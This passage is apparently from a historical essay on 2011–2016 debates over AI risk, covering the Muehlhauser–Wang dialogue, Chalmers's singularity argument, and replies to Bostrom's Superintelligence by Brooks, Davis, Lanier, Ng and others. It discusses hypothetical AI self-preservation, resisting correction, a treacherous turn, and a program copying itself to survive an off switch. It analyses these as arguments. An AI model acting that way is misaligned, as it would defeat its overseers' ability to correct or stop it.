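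Readers of the dialogue sharply criticized Goertzel, who had also said that he suspected extrasensory perception was real. One wrote that the exchange had "significantly decreased" their belief that he was a careful thinker about AI. Another reader, commenting on *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, suggested that the AI risk thinkers did not need to defend the orthogonality thesis, because the burden was on their opponents to show that intelligence and goals are related.

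Wang gave a more systematic reply in Muehlhauser and Wang (2012), *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*. He defined intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. He argued that such a system forms new goals from experience that do not follow logically from its original ones, so the designers who choose its first goals cannot determine its later ones. He concluded that safety would depend mainly on educating the machine, as it does with children, since nobody can require parents to give birth only to babies who will never become criminals. Researchers would have to learn how to educate an AGI by interacting with "baby AGIs", so they could not solve the problem before they had one.

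Muehlhauser distinguished between final goals, which a system pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it adopts to achieve them. He agreed that instrumental goals would change with experience but thought an advanced AGI would protect its final ones. Wang did not accept that a system's initial goals would stay in control. He intended his own research program, NARS, to work as he described, and said researchers could learn almost nothing about it from theories about agents like AIXI.

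Muehlhauser and Wang also disagreed about whether to slow down research. Muehlhauser wanted work on safety to advance faster than work on making AI more capable. Wang did not think anyone had enough evidence to ask others to slow down, and wrote that banning research because of "imaginary risks" did as much harm as risky research. Muehlhauser asked whether Wang would say the same about making bird flu more deadly, and Wang did not answer directly.

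A LessWrong reader pointed out that if AGI is like a child whose upbringing cannot guarantee its character, as Wang argued, research into guaranteed safety may be pointless, but building AGI also looks more dangerous. Another reader replied that badly raised people rarely become mass murderers, and someone else asked how safe an average person would be with superhuman power. One newcomer found Wang far more persuasive than Muehlhauser, whose replies were full of jargon and links to other papers. Wang ended the dialogue after thirteen days, writing that both had made their beliefs clear and that trying to convince each other would not be an efficient use of time.

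### Chalmers's paper and its critics

Goertzel's example of the kind of clear argument he was asking for was "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", which the philosopher David Chalmers had published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010. Muehlhauser wished that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written the paper ten years earlier.

Chalmers put Good's intelligence explosion into numbered premises: there will be human-level AI, it will lead to AI more intelligent than any person, and that will lead to AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each premise was conditional on nothing intervening, such as a war or a decision to stop. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for the later ones, so his conclusion was much weaker than a hard takeoff. The argument depends on the assumption that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate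 gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. This assumption plays the same role as Yudkowsky's claim that *k* could exceed one.

In 2012 the journal printed responses from philosophers and scientists, including several AI researchers. Drew McDermott of Yale, who had criticised his own field for exaggerated claims since the 1970s, thought the argument failed and doubted that the gains would keep accumulating as it required. Yudkowsky had told Hanson he wanted to see this kind of reply, in which a mainstream researcher objected to a specific step.

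Hutter's response, "Can Intelligence Explode?", distinguished an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. If a society of simulated minds ran on faster and faster computers, outsiders would see it accelerate enormously. The minds inside would notice only that the outside world had slowed down, and they would not necessarily be any more intelligent. In his response, "Philosophers & Futurists, Catch Up!", Schmidhuber complained that Chalmers had overlooked existing research on self-improving programs, including Schmidhuber's own. Goertzel, who had refused to pause his own work, asked whether humans should build an "AI nanny", a machine somewhat more intelligent than they were that would restrain everyone's work and delay the singularity until people understood it better.

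Chalmers replied to the contributors later that year, focusing on those who had engaged closely with his argument. Much of the symposium discussed questions such as whether a person copied into a computer would be conscious or would still be the same person. These questions took up much of his paper and suited the journal, but they have little bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

### Opposed views in one book

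*Singularity Hypotheses*, the 2012 collection in which Springer reprinted the AAAI panel's interim report, paired many of its chapters with a short reply by another writer. Robin Hanson replied to the introductory paper by Muehlhauser and Salamon, arguing that their worry had little to do with machines, because any generation that lives through rapid change may find that its descendants have different values and more power. Yudkowsky replied to two philosophers who thought that progress in AI and neuroscience was slowing down. Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors compared belief in the singularity to religious faith held without evidence. Horvitz had made the same comparison in the press, but they gave a full argument for it.

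In his chapter, Itamar Arel, the machine learning researcher who also criticised the panel's report, argued that conflict with humans would be inevitable if engineers based AGI on reinforcement learning. He also suggested that combining deep learning with reinforcement learning was a plausible way to build AGI. Arel specialised in these methods, which Hibbard had trusted and Yudkowsky had dismissed.

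The format guaranteed that each author got an answer, but the replies were only a page or two long and the authors had no room to respond. Readers could see where people disagreed but not whether anyone had a good rejoinder. The email debates were ruder and more repetitive, but in them Hibbard and Yudkowsky made each other restate their positions.

### Who took part

Most of the participants already belonged to the small group of people who took AGI seriously. The three people on Muehlhauser's own list, *Muehlhauser Interview Series On AGI* (lukeprog, 2012), were Goertzel, Wang and Hibbard, all regulars at the AGI conferences. Hibbard's record of his work, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, includes papers at five of those conferences and many letters to The New York Times, but no papers at the main machine learning conferences. Exceptions included McDermott, Arel and Schmidhuber, whose laboratory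 was well known for its neural networks.

Even among AGI researchers, only a few people took part in the debates. Wang told Muehlhauser that most of them did not accept Yudkowsky's approach to Friendly AI but, in his words, "have not bothered to criticize it". Hibbard later reached a wider audience. In September 2014, he and Muehlhauser published an article on AI safety in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine that the main American computing society sends to its members.

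## AI researchers' replies to Bostrom's Superintelligence, 2014–2015

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave AI researchers a full written argument to read and criticise, which Goertzel had asked the Singularity Institute for. Many of them heard about the book second-hand. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it, Stephen Hawking gave similar warnings, and most people learned that these men were afraid without learning why. Between October 2014 and October 2015, several researchers published replies under their own names, some to the book and others to the news coverage. In his review of the book, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, Miles Brundage complained that mischaracterisations of Bostrom's ideas "abound".

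### Whether human-level AI was too distant to worry about

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose ideas Yudkowsky had criticised in 2008, published the essay *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* in November 2014 on the blog of his company, Rethink Robotics, and then on Robohub, a robotics news site. He told everybody to relax and said he thought it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years".

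Brooks used robots he knew well as examples. He thought the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner made by his previous company, perhaps had more will of its own than any other robot. It comes out on schedule and finds its way around furniture that someone has moved. When it detects the sound of dirt in its airflow, it circles until the sound falls below a set level. But it does not know that people or houses exist, so it cannot know that its job is to clean people's houses. Baxter, his newer factory robot, backs off when it bumps into someone, but cannot connect the person in its way with the person who trains it.

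Brooks saw no quick way to give robots a general understanding of the world. Lenat's Cyc had failed to produce one after twenty years of collecting facts. Deep learning could identify pictures of cats but did little to give a machine an understanding of what a cat is, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. (Language models built with deep learning now easily answer questions about these things.) Brooks also did not expect faster computers to solve the problem. As a comparison, he noted that aeroplanes had flown for more than a century before anyone got one to land on a branch as a bird does, and that engineers managed it mainly by working out the mathematics of stalling.

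Brooks then cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts had made similar predictions, and both tended to expect it 15 to 25 years from when they were writing. Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". He added that, with spectacular luck, there would be AI with "the intentionality of a lizard" within 30 years.

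Sotala pointed out in a comment that if everyone is guessing, human-level AI might come soon or take a very long time, and nobody should be confident either way. Rob Bensinger quoted the comment in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). He imagined someone in 1850 who knew about all the failed attempts to build a flying machine. That person had good reason to doubt that anyone would succeed within 60 years, but would have needed a good theory of flight to declare that success was centuries away.

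Bostrom had discussed the same study in his first chapter. He wrote that two decades suits people who predict radical change, because it is close enough to attract attention but far enough away for imagined breakthroughs to happen. He added that early optimists' mistakes showed neither that AI was impossible nor how far off it was. He also thought the chance of no human-level AI by 2075, or even 2100, was higher than 10%. The philosopher John Searle, who had reviewed the book, still described Bostrom as warning that intelligent computers would arrive "soon".

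Bensinger argued that even if Bostrom did not expect AGI soon, there was reason to start work on safety, because safe AGI might take longer to build than AGI. Learning that AGI was 200 years away would be little comfort if safe AGI was 250 years away. Another reason to start early was that AGI might come sooner than anyone expected. Stuart Russell made a similar point in "Of Myths and Moonshine", a comment on the website Edge, using the story of Rutherford and Szilard to argue that a breakthrough may be hours away when an authority thinks it is centuries away.

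Bensinger and Sotala were right that Brooks was too confident, but neither said much about his main evidence, which was decades of trying to make robots understand their surroundings. If major parts of AGI are missing, it is hard to know what to make safe. Bensinger cited codes designed to resist quantum computers as one example of useful early work. Cryptographers could prepare for those machines because mathematicians had already worked out what a quantum computer could do to existing codes, but nobody could describe an AGI that precisely. In the LessWrong thread *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI*, one commenter found Brooks "a little glib" but agreed with most of what he wrote, and thought safety research was probably premature.

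Some researchers had dismissed the subject more briefly before the book came out. In January 2013 the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price argued in The New York Times that biology had produced human intelligence with "the glop inside our skulls", so people who understood the glop could in principle do the same artificially. He granted that this might prove too difficult, but asked whether readers would bet their grandchildren on it. Eyal Dechter replied that he was "not remotely worried" in *Is AI scary?* (2013), a post on the blog of a machine learning group whose site is now at Princeton. He considered his pessimism about AI informed because he had spent many months on an algorithm of his own, but he chose not to explain it. His difficulties were some evidence that human-level AI was not close, but a poor answer to Price, who was asking how much risk to accept when nobody can be sure.

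### Whether a dangerous machine needs a will of its own

Brooks did not name Bostrom or his book. He took his examples of the fear of AI from films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *I, Robot*, in which a computer decides people cannot be trusted and starts killing them. These choices hardly affect his argument about time, which applies to any kind of advanced AI. But he also argued that a machine could be evil towards people only if it intended harm and understood human goals and motives, and that deep learning gave machines no wants.

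Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued in December 2014 that people who feared AI were confusing intelligence with autonomy. His essay, "AI Won't Exterminate Us — It Will Empower Us", appeared in the online magazine Backchannel. In a 2017 lecture, he illustrated the distinction with AlphaGo, a program that had beaten the best human players of the board game Go. He said that AlphaGo did not know it had won, and called it "a fancy calculator" that worked on moves instead of multiplication. He thought people expect intelligence and autonomy to go together because they do in humans.

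Searle denied that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had literally played chess, because it was not conscious of anything. By the same reasoning, he argued, a superintelligent computer would have no real beliefs or desires and could not set out to destroy anyone.

Russell gave the clearest reply in a comment on Edge, which MIRI reprinted in part. He wrote that the main worry was an AI system's ability to make good decisions, as judged by a measure its human designer specified, and not "spooky emergent consciousness". He saw two problems. The first is that the designer's measure may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down. The second is Omohundro's point about AI drives, that a sufficiently capable system will seek to survive and acquire resources.

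Russell put the first problem in mathematical terms. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and one of those may be something people care about. This happens when the variables compete. For example, a machine might divide 100 units of electricity between a factory, which gets *x*, and a hospital, which gets *y*. If the objective counts only *x*, the best plan is *x* = 100 and *y* = 0. That plan is still best if the designers include the hospital but value it slightly too little, and tell the machine to maximise *x* + 0.9*y*. In both cases, the machine cuts off the hospital's power without having any feelings about it.

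Bensinger answered Searle with Searle's own example of Deep Blue. He argued that someone trapped on a giant chessboard, where Deep Blue moves a robotic knight that can crush people, would care about which positions Deep Blue tends to bring about and how good it is at this, not whether it really "plays chess." He also cited the trading firm Knight Capital, whose faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 by efficiently doing what its programmers had mistakenly told it to do.

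Bostrom had anticipated Searle's objection. The book's definition of superintelligence is "noncommittal regarding qualia", meaning that it leaves open whether the machine has conscious experience. A footnote that mentions Searle adds that the book does not assume true intentionality either. Searle addresses neither passage in his review. Although he had read the book, he argued against the idea of AI risk found in films, as did Brooks, who had not mentioned the book. Brooks made a stronger point when he wrote that a machine would have to understand people deeply to outwit them. Bostrom agreed, and expected that a superintelligence could do so.

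Etzioni's argument is harder to answer, because designers can choose how much autonomy to give a machine. Karnofsky had used the word "tool" for a program that calculates and leaves the decision to a person, whereas Russell's reply assumes that the system acts on its own decisions. When LessWrong member SeekingEternity posted a link to the essay, one commenter traced the disagreement to the definition of intelligence. If intelligence is the ability to pursue goals past obstacles, an intelligent machine pursues goals by definition. But if it is the ability to find good solutions among a huge number of possibilities, "little follows", and the danger depends on how the designers connect planning to action. Muehlhauser noted in the thread that Etzioni had already published a paper on safety in 1994.

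In his book's section on tools, Bostrom argued that a powerful search might return a plan that meets the programmer's formal criterion in some harmful way nobody had thought of. Bensinger added that companies had financial reasons to make AI more powerful and general, and that it would probably become more autonomous as a result. Bostrom's argument is a reason to expect harm even if people don't combine intelligence with autonomy, and Bensinger's is a reason to expect that they will. Neither shows that intelligence brings autonomy. Bensinger's is also a prediction about business, on which an AI researcher has no special authority.

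Etzioni also made Brooks's argument about time, saying in a 2016 *Scientific American* interview, *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, that AI had a long way to go before people should worry about handing the world over to machines. After he published his poll of AAAI Fellows that year, Dafoe and Russell complained that he was "not even addressing" Bostrom's explanation of the danger.

The psychologist Steven Pinker partly agreed with Bostrom, apparently without realising it. He wrote on Edge that people who imagined AI taking over were projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto it, and that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Muehlhauser replied in MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) that this was Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Pinker found it reassuring that an intelligent machine need not want power for its own sake, but Bostrom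 thought that a machine with almost any goal would want power as a means to achieve it. Pinker did not mention this argument in his comment.

### Whether greater intelligence brings overwhelming power

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote the most careful of the critical reviews. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) thanked Muehlhauser for feedback, so he had been in touch with MIRI before he published. The review appeared in March 2015 in *Artificial Intelligence*, a leading journal where mainstream AI researchers were likely to see it.

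Davis called the first three chapters of *Superintelligence* the best survey he had seen of the possible routes to superhuman intelligence. He also explained that Bostrom's AI need not be malicious. An AI told to make exactly one million paperclips might use up the resources of the universe checking that it had counted correctly.

Davis's first objection was that Bostrom treated intelligence as a single number. Bostrom modelled a system's rate of improvement as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Once an AI does most of the work on itself, the effort rises with its intelligence *I*. If the difficulty *R* stays constant, then d*I*/d*t* = *cI*/*R*, where *c* is a constant, and intelligence grows exponentially. Davis expected Bostrom to call the single number a simplification, but thought that without it there was much less reason to expect a quick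 jump from human to superhuman intelligence.

Davis also questioned whether intelligence brings power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans their dominance. Davis replied that a much larger increase before humans appeared had not brought dominance. Bostrom compared the relation of a superintelligence to a person with that of a person to a mouse, but Davis asked, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" He gave little weight to extra speed, since a slower machine can do anything that one ten times as fast can do if someone is willing to wait ten times as long. He found it incredible that an AI could defeat eight billion people who objected to being enslaved or killed.

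Bensinger replied to Davis's review in February 2015 in MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. He called the review one of the more substantive critiques of MIRI's assumptions that he had seen, but thought Davis had exaggerated some of Bostrom's claims. Bostrom never wrote that intelligence could be infinite or would make a machine omnipotent, and he labelled his equations "for illustration only". Another reader sympathetic to Bostrom, in *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, thought Davis had not significantly misrepresented the book.

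Bensinger answered the objection to treating intelligence as a single number with a version of the argument borrowed from Chalmers. This version assumes only that programming ability helps a system write a better programmer, and that programming has some connection to other skills. Bensinger then listed what would still be uncertain, including whether programming ability would keep accelerating or repeatedly stall, and whether skills such as strategy would improve along with it or lag far behind. Chalmers's version removes Davis's objection to the mathematics but leaves much of his doubt about the speed of improvement.

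Bensinger's answer about speed is better. With the millionfold speed advantage that Yudkowsky had described, an AI would do about 2,700 years of thinking in a day. In a war or a race to invent something, the slower side loses, even though Davis was right that a slower thinker would eventually reach the same results. Bensinger admitted that speed would help less if a discovery required, say, a huge particle accelerator, because the AI would have to wait while someone built it. Littman had made a similar point to Kruel in 2011. Bensinger thought that having to wait for equipment would also make the AI easier to monitor.

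His answer about the eight billion people was weaker. He pointed out that humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees without being omnipotent. But that comparison assumes a gap as large as the one between the two species, which is what Davis doubted. It also leaves out that humans control the electricity an AI would need, a kind of control chimpanzees never had over humans. Bostrom's figures on the speed of neurons and transistors show that a very large gap is physically possible, but they are not evidence that the first AGI would have such an advantage, or would gain it before people noticed.

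### Whether a machine that understood ethics would follow it

Davis thought Bostrom was wrong to treat giving a machine ethics as harder than giving it intelligence. Bostrom wrote that a programmer would have to reduce definitions of moral terms to operations on a computer's memory. This reminded Davis of 1960s arguments that machines could never think because they only manipulate registers. Since Bostrom assumed that researchers would overcome that obstacle for intelligence, Davis asked why they could not also overcome it for ethics.

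Davis argued that an AI would need to understand ethics, because it could not follow a story without some grasp of what the characters thought was right. Bostrom also expected a superintelligence to be a master manipulator, and Davis thought a machine that seemed completely amoral would be bad at manipulating people. He saw no great "technical difficulty in getting it to follow that morality" once an AI understood human morality.

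Davis proposed that an AI's designers choose a group of admirable people who are dead, so that the AI cannot change their opinions. The designers would have the AI learn about these people from their biographies and instruct it not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. Davis offered this only as a minimum standard, to prevent enslavement and extermination.

Bensinger mainly answered that an AI could understand human morality without adopting it, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. Yudkowsky had made the same distinction to Hibbard, and Muehlhauser had repeated it in 2012. The distinction corrects Davis's remark about technical difficulty but does not refute his method, which has a separate step for turning understanding into a goal. The remaining question is whether designers can make an AI act on an instruction as they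 meant it.

Bensinger thought the difficulty lay in when to install Davis's rule. If designers install it before the AI is intelligent, they have to define "preference" and "disapproval" themselves, and they will make mistakes. If they wait until the AI can work out the definitions, they already need some assurance that it will report them honestly and act on them. He thought computer vision was different because designers could leave it to a blind AGI and see whether its solution worked, whereas people disagree about ethics and would have trouble checking the answer. An AI that was bad at ethics could also become more powerful without improving at it.

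This argument is strong if an AI becomes powerful before it learns much about people. If it learns ordinary human ideas while it is still weak, designers have time to try Davis's instruction and see how it goes wrong. Language models have since supported the first half of Davis's case, because they can describe common moral opinions long before they are capable of taking over. As Bensinger said, whether a model reliably acts on those opinions is a separate question.

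Bostrom's position was closer to Davis's than Davis or the tone of the reply suggests. Bostrom too wanted to fix an AI's values to "an object at a particular time", partly so that the AI could not satisfy them by changing people, and Bensinger acknowledged that Davis's dead exemplars were a version of this idea. The AI risk thinkers also conceded some merit in an argument by the AGI researcher Richard Loosemore, which Bensinger had described as similar to Davis's. Loosemore had ridiculed a scenario in which an AI told to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip, arguing that a machine so bad at understanding its instructions would not be intelligent enough to be dangerous. In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, Sotala (2015) wrote that after long discussions on Facebook he had finally understood Loosemore's point, "and it is indeed an important one".

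Davis's argument about control was weaker. He proposed putting an off switch inside every robot where the robot could not reach it, attached if necessary to a small grenade. This would work only if someone knew when to use it, and the review does not mention Bostrom's treacherous turn, which would come without warning. A program that had copied itself to other computers would also survive the grenade.

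But Bensinger did not answer what may be Davis's best point. Bostrom hoped that a superintelligence might find a better morality than people have now. Davis, though a sceptic, was more cautious. He thought this was dangerous because a machine that looked for the ultimate truth about ethics might conclude that people were vermin and replace them with a worthier species. Even if it was right, he wrote, people would be entitled to stop it. He would feel safer with a machine that followed the morality of 2014, or even of 1700.

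### Whether the whole idea was a myth

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his early work on virtual reality, objected to the conversation itself in *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014). He was responding to news about Musk's and Hawking's fears, and the mention of Bostrom's book came from Edge's editor, John Brockman, in his introduction. Lanier had been chief scientist of a company that Google bought for its face recognition, and he liked the techniques and called them useful. He considered it a myth that they were leading to a new form of life that would surpass people and take over.

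Lanier thought the myth harmed the field, because people who believed it promised too much, and funding and careers collapsed when the promises failed. It also made the public too trusting. A recommendation system influences what people choose and then learns from their choices, so nobody can tell how far it measures their tastes and how far it manipulates them. His main example was translation programs, which at the time needed new translations from millions of people every day. The companies did not pay these translators, and presenting the program as an independent mind made it easier to forget them. Marie Boran (2026) wrote in a July column that Lanier's ideas had become "more prescient with age", and singled out his warnings about the economics of the internet.

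Lanier compared belief in superintelligence to belief in a god who will run the world, and the owners of the biggest computers to a priesthood. Horvitz had made a similar comparison in 2009. The comparison may explain why some people found the idea attractive, but it doesn't show whether Bostrom's argument is sound. The complaint about broken promises applies more to people who predicted that AI would soon succeed than to Bostrom, who asked for caution and expected AI later than many researchers did.

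Lanier made one argument about the danger, using the example of a cheap drone that anyone can print and that kills people. He saw no important difference between terrorists or disaffected teenagers sending out these drones and an AI taking over the printers to do it. He argued that the harm comes from the drone, which he called the actuator, so society has to control drones, and that talking about AI is "a massive misdirection".

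In a MIRI footnote, Muehlhauser compared Lanier's argument about dangerous equipment to saying that humans rule the planet because of their bodies and not their intelligence. The reply is reasonable, because a superintelligence could look for another way to act whenever someone blocked the first. Russell added in his comment that a machine connected to the internet could reach billions of screens and much of the world's infrastructure. Still, Lanier was right that limiting access to dangerous equipment helps against both people and machines. Davis likewise wanted conventional, well-understood programs to run power grids and nuclear weapons. Neither Muehlhauser nor Russell discussed the unpaid translators, whose complaint would be just as valid if superintelligence turned out to be dangerous.

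Others in the Edge discussion attacked arguments that Bostrom had not made. The physicist Lee Smolin thought the worry rested only on a prediction based on Moore's law, the long-running trend of cheaper and faster computer chips. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, did not see why an AI would gain anything by making itself unalterable. Resisting alteration is one of Omohundro's AI drives, and Bostrom explains it at length in his book. Muehlhauser suspected that the contributors had not had time to read it.

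Russell agreed that there had been many unconvincing warnings about AI, based on Moore's law or on machines spontaneously becoming conscious and evil. But he wrote that the critics were answering those warnings and ignoring the better arguments from Omohundro and Bostrom. He wanted AI researchers to change their aim from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values", and to treat this as part of their job, much as nuclear fusion researchers treat containment. He did not want basic research to be regulated. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, also sided with Bostrom, and wrote on Edge that the AAAI had been addressing the ethics of intelligent machines for five years.

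### Dietterich and Horvitz in between

Tom Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, and Eric Horvitz published *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* in late January 2015, a few weeks after AI risk thinkers and AI researchers had met in Puerto Rico. Dietterich and Horvitz had both sat on the AAAI's 2009 panel. In an early version of the article, they wrote that AI doomsday scenarios "belong more in the realm of science fiction than science fact".

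A LessWrong member posted an extract from an article by Dietterich and Horvitz as evidence that they were playing down the risk of human extinction. The user jsteinhardt thought this didn't fit what he knew of the two men, and objected that the extract stopped in the middle of a paragraph. The article went on to say that "a great deal of work" remained. The member added the missing text, and the thread is now titled *(misleading title removed)*. Another commenter pointed out that Dietterich and Horvitz were the second and third signatories listed on the Future of Life Institute's open letter on AI research, and that Nate Soares of MIRI had presented one of MIRI's open problems at an AAAI workshop that Dietterich attended.

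The member who posted the extract made one good criticism, that Dietterich and Horvitz never discussed whether superintelligence would make control much harder. Dietterich and Horvitz revised the article for the October issue of *Communications of the ACM* and left out the sentence about science fiction (*Rise of Concerns about AI*, 2015). They urged computer scientists to keep investigating how people might lose control of machines, even if they judged the risks "very small and far in the future". They also asked for deeper study of superintelligence and, if the risk proved significant, for new safety practices.

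Dietterich and Horvitz remained sceptical of an intelligence explosion because, they wrote, it ran counter to what was known about computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory a problem requires. Many problems in learning and reasoning become enormously harder as they get larger, whatever program is used. The 2009 panel's report had lacked a specific technical reason of this kind. However, the same limits apply to human brains, so they are better evidence that intelligence cannot grow forever than that it must stop near the human level. Dietterich and Horvitz acknowledged that nobody had studied the question formally, and that self-improvement might still bring "significant jumps in competencies".

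Dietterich and Horvitz gave priority to nearer problems, including bugs, cyberattacks, sudden handovers of control between people and machines, and the effect of automation on wages. Another, which overlapped with Bostrom's concerns, was that a self-driving car told to get to the airport as quickly as possible might drive at 125 miles an hour and endanger pedestrians. In the early version of this example, the car drove at 300 miles an hour and ran them over. Dietterich and Horvitz recognised that many stories about superintelligence describe versions of the same problem. They proposed a machine that works out what people intend, checks whether most people would find the request reasonable, and stops to "ask for directions" when necessary.

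Russell could have endorsed that as a research goal. For a superintelligence, though, it assumes that the machine will accept correction even when correction would prevent it from completing its task. Omohundro had argued why it might not, and Dietterich and Horvitz did not address his argument. They did cite Good's paper on the intelligence explosion and Bostrom's book, whereas Horvitz's panel had mentioned only novels and films when it described people who expected catastrophe.

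### Alexander's list and how far the camps agreed

The press often presented the debate as two camps. Motherboard put Musk and Hawking on one side and Brooks on the other, and praised Brooks's essay as an "internet suplex" against fear-mongering. In May 2015 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander questioned this division in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on Slate Star Codex. He wrote that when he first became interested in AI risk, around 2007, people told him to come back when someone "besides random Internet crackpots" believed in it. After Gates, Hawking and Musk had spoken up, people told him that no real expert believed in it.

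Alexander answered the claim that no real expert was worried about AI risk by listing experts who were. Krakovna (2015) quoted his criteria in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*. Alexander included only full professors at good universities with many highly cited papers, and well-respected scientists at big companies. The list included Russell, McAllester, Legg, Hutter and Schmidhuber. It disproved the claim, but it could not show how common the worry was. Several people on the list were AGI researchers, who had taken superintelligence seriously for years.

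He also argued that the camps differed less than the press suggested. In his view, the sceptics repeatedly argued that human-level AI was far off and that banning AI research would be foolish, and the leading AI risk thinkers agreed with both points. He described both sides as wanting a few capable people to start working on the problem without anyone panicking.

Bostrom and Muehlhauser expected human-level AI later than the most-cited researchers did, so critics who accused them of thinking it was imminent were mistaken. Russell rejected regulation of basic research. Davis, though a sceptic, had "no objection" to rules that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence, but he did not think they needed to affect any research in the foreseeable future.

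The claim that both sides wanted some people to start work on AI risk describes Dietterich and Horvitz almost exactly, but Davis less well. Davis thought people should discuss how to prevent a disaster, but he disagreed with Bostrom that the ethics of AI deserved some of the next generation's best mathematicians, because he considered ethics one of the easier problems. The claim does not describe Brooks, who called worrying about intentionally evil AI "an immense waste of time", or Andrew Ng, who made a similar point by comparing the worry to one about overpopulation on Mars. Lanier thought that treating AI as a future being was itself harmful, so he probably would not have welcomed an institute to study it.

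Alexander's summary also leaves out the question Davis and Bensinger spent the most effort on: whether a capable machine would have the wrong goals unless someone first solved a difficult problem. Two people can agree that AGI is a century away and that nobody should ban research, and still disagree about this question.

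## Remarks to the press and debates before an audience

Ernest Davis set out his doubts about superintelligence in a journal review, but far more people heard the researchers' side through a remark by Andrew Ng. Ng had taught AI at Stanford, built AI systems at Google and become chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. In 2015 he said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. The remark became a standard reply to the AI risk thinkers, and its wording changed as Ng and others repeated it.

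### Where the Mars remark came from

Ng made the comparison in an interview with the news site Fusion. Siegel (2015) linked to the interview from Robohub on 27 February 2015, in *The case against killer robots*, and its text survives on Splinter under the same title. The reporter presented Ng as answering Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, and described those two as "not intimately familiar with today's technologies". The article does not mention Bostrom's book or Omohundro's paper.

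Ng told the reporter that he saw no realistic path from the software he worked on to software that would "turn evil", and that most people he talked to did not think computers were on the way to being conscious. When the reporter asked whether there might be sentient AI in 40 years, Ng said that human-level AI would need very different algorithms, since translation programs trained on nearly every text that existed in both English and Chinese still translated worse than people who had read a tiny fraction of it. (Language models now translate far better, but they too learn from much more text than any person could read.) The reporter told readers that Ng had not answered the question about sentient AI.

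Ng then compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He granted that in hundreds of years Mars might be so crowded and polluted that people were dying there, but he thought it was "just not productive to work on that right now". He allowed that evil AI might likewise appear in hundreds or thousands of years, but he was more worried that machines would take people's jobs faster than industrialisation had.

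Ng used the comparison again in March 2015, at a conference held by the chipmaker Nvidia. The blog post *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023) quotes a version from that year in which he allowed that there could be "a race of killer robots in the far future". In the Fusion interview he had spoken only of AI turning evil, and the term "killer robots" was in the headline. By March 2016 he was using the term for the whole fear. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he told the Structure Data conference in San Francisco, the day after Google's AlphaGo had won a game of Go, that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars". He added that he didn't mind if other people started committees to study the matter but did not want to be on one, though he had already served on the AAAI panel of 2008–2009.

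"Killer robots" is also a common name for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision, which an army could build without superintelligence. In 2017, 116 technology leaders asked the United Nations to ban such weapons. In *AI's Promise and Risks*, Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne (2017) treated Ng's remark about evil machines in the distant future as a comment on weapons policy. They presented him as someone less concerned and quoted a version of the remark that added "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out".

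Ng came closest to Bostrom's subject in an answer he wrote himself on the question site Quora. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he compared overpopulation on Mars with "AI evil superintelligence". But people, including those on the other side of the debate, remembered the robots. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, used the remark to represent what he called the "techno-skeptic position", and in the version Quotewise reproduces, he refers to "a rise of killer robots".

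### What the comparison assumes

Ng's comparison of dangerous AI to overpopulation on Mars works if both problems are centuries away, nobody can do useful work on them yet, and people will see them coming in time. Overpopulation would be gradual and easy to see. A colony of 1,000 people growing by 2% a year would need about 350 years to reach a million, and a yearly census would show the growth. But the AI risk thinkers feared an intelligence explosion or a treacherous turn because either could come with little warning.

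Ng's dates were also later than those of many colleagues. The most-cited AI researchers who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 50% chance that machines able to do most jobs would exist by 2050. Ng also said "I don't know" in the same sentence as his estimate of hundreds or thousands of years. That uncertainty was honest, but it was also a reason to be cautious about ruling out 50 years.

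Experts' forecasts about their own specialities could go wrong quickly. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a profile of Bostrom in The New Yorker, describes a forecast by Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In October 2014 he predicted that it would take at least twenty years of basic research before a machine could describe what was in a picture. A month later Google announced a program that produced captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio replied that the program only associated objects with words and did not understand what it saw. He may have been right about that, but machines could do the task much sooner than he had predicted.

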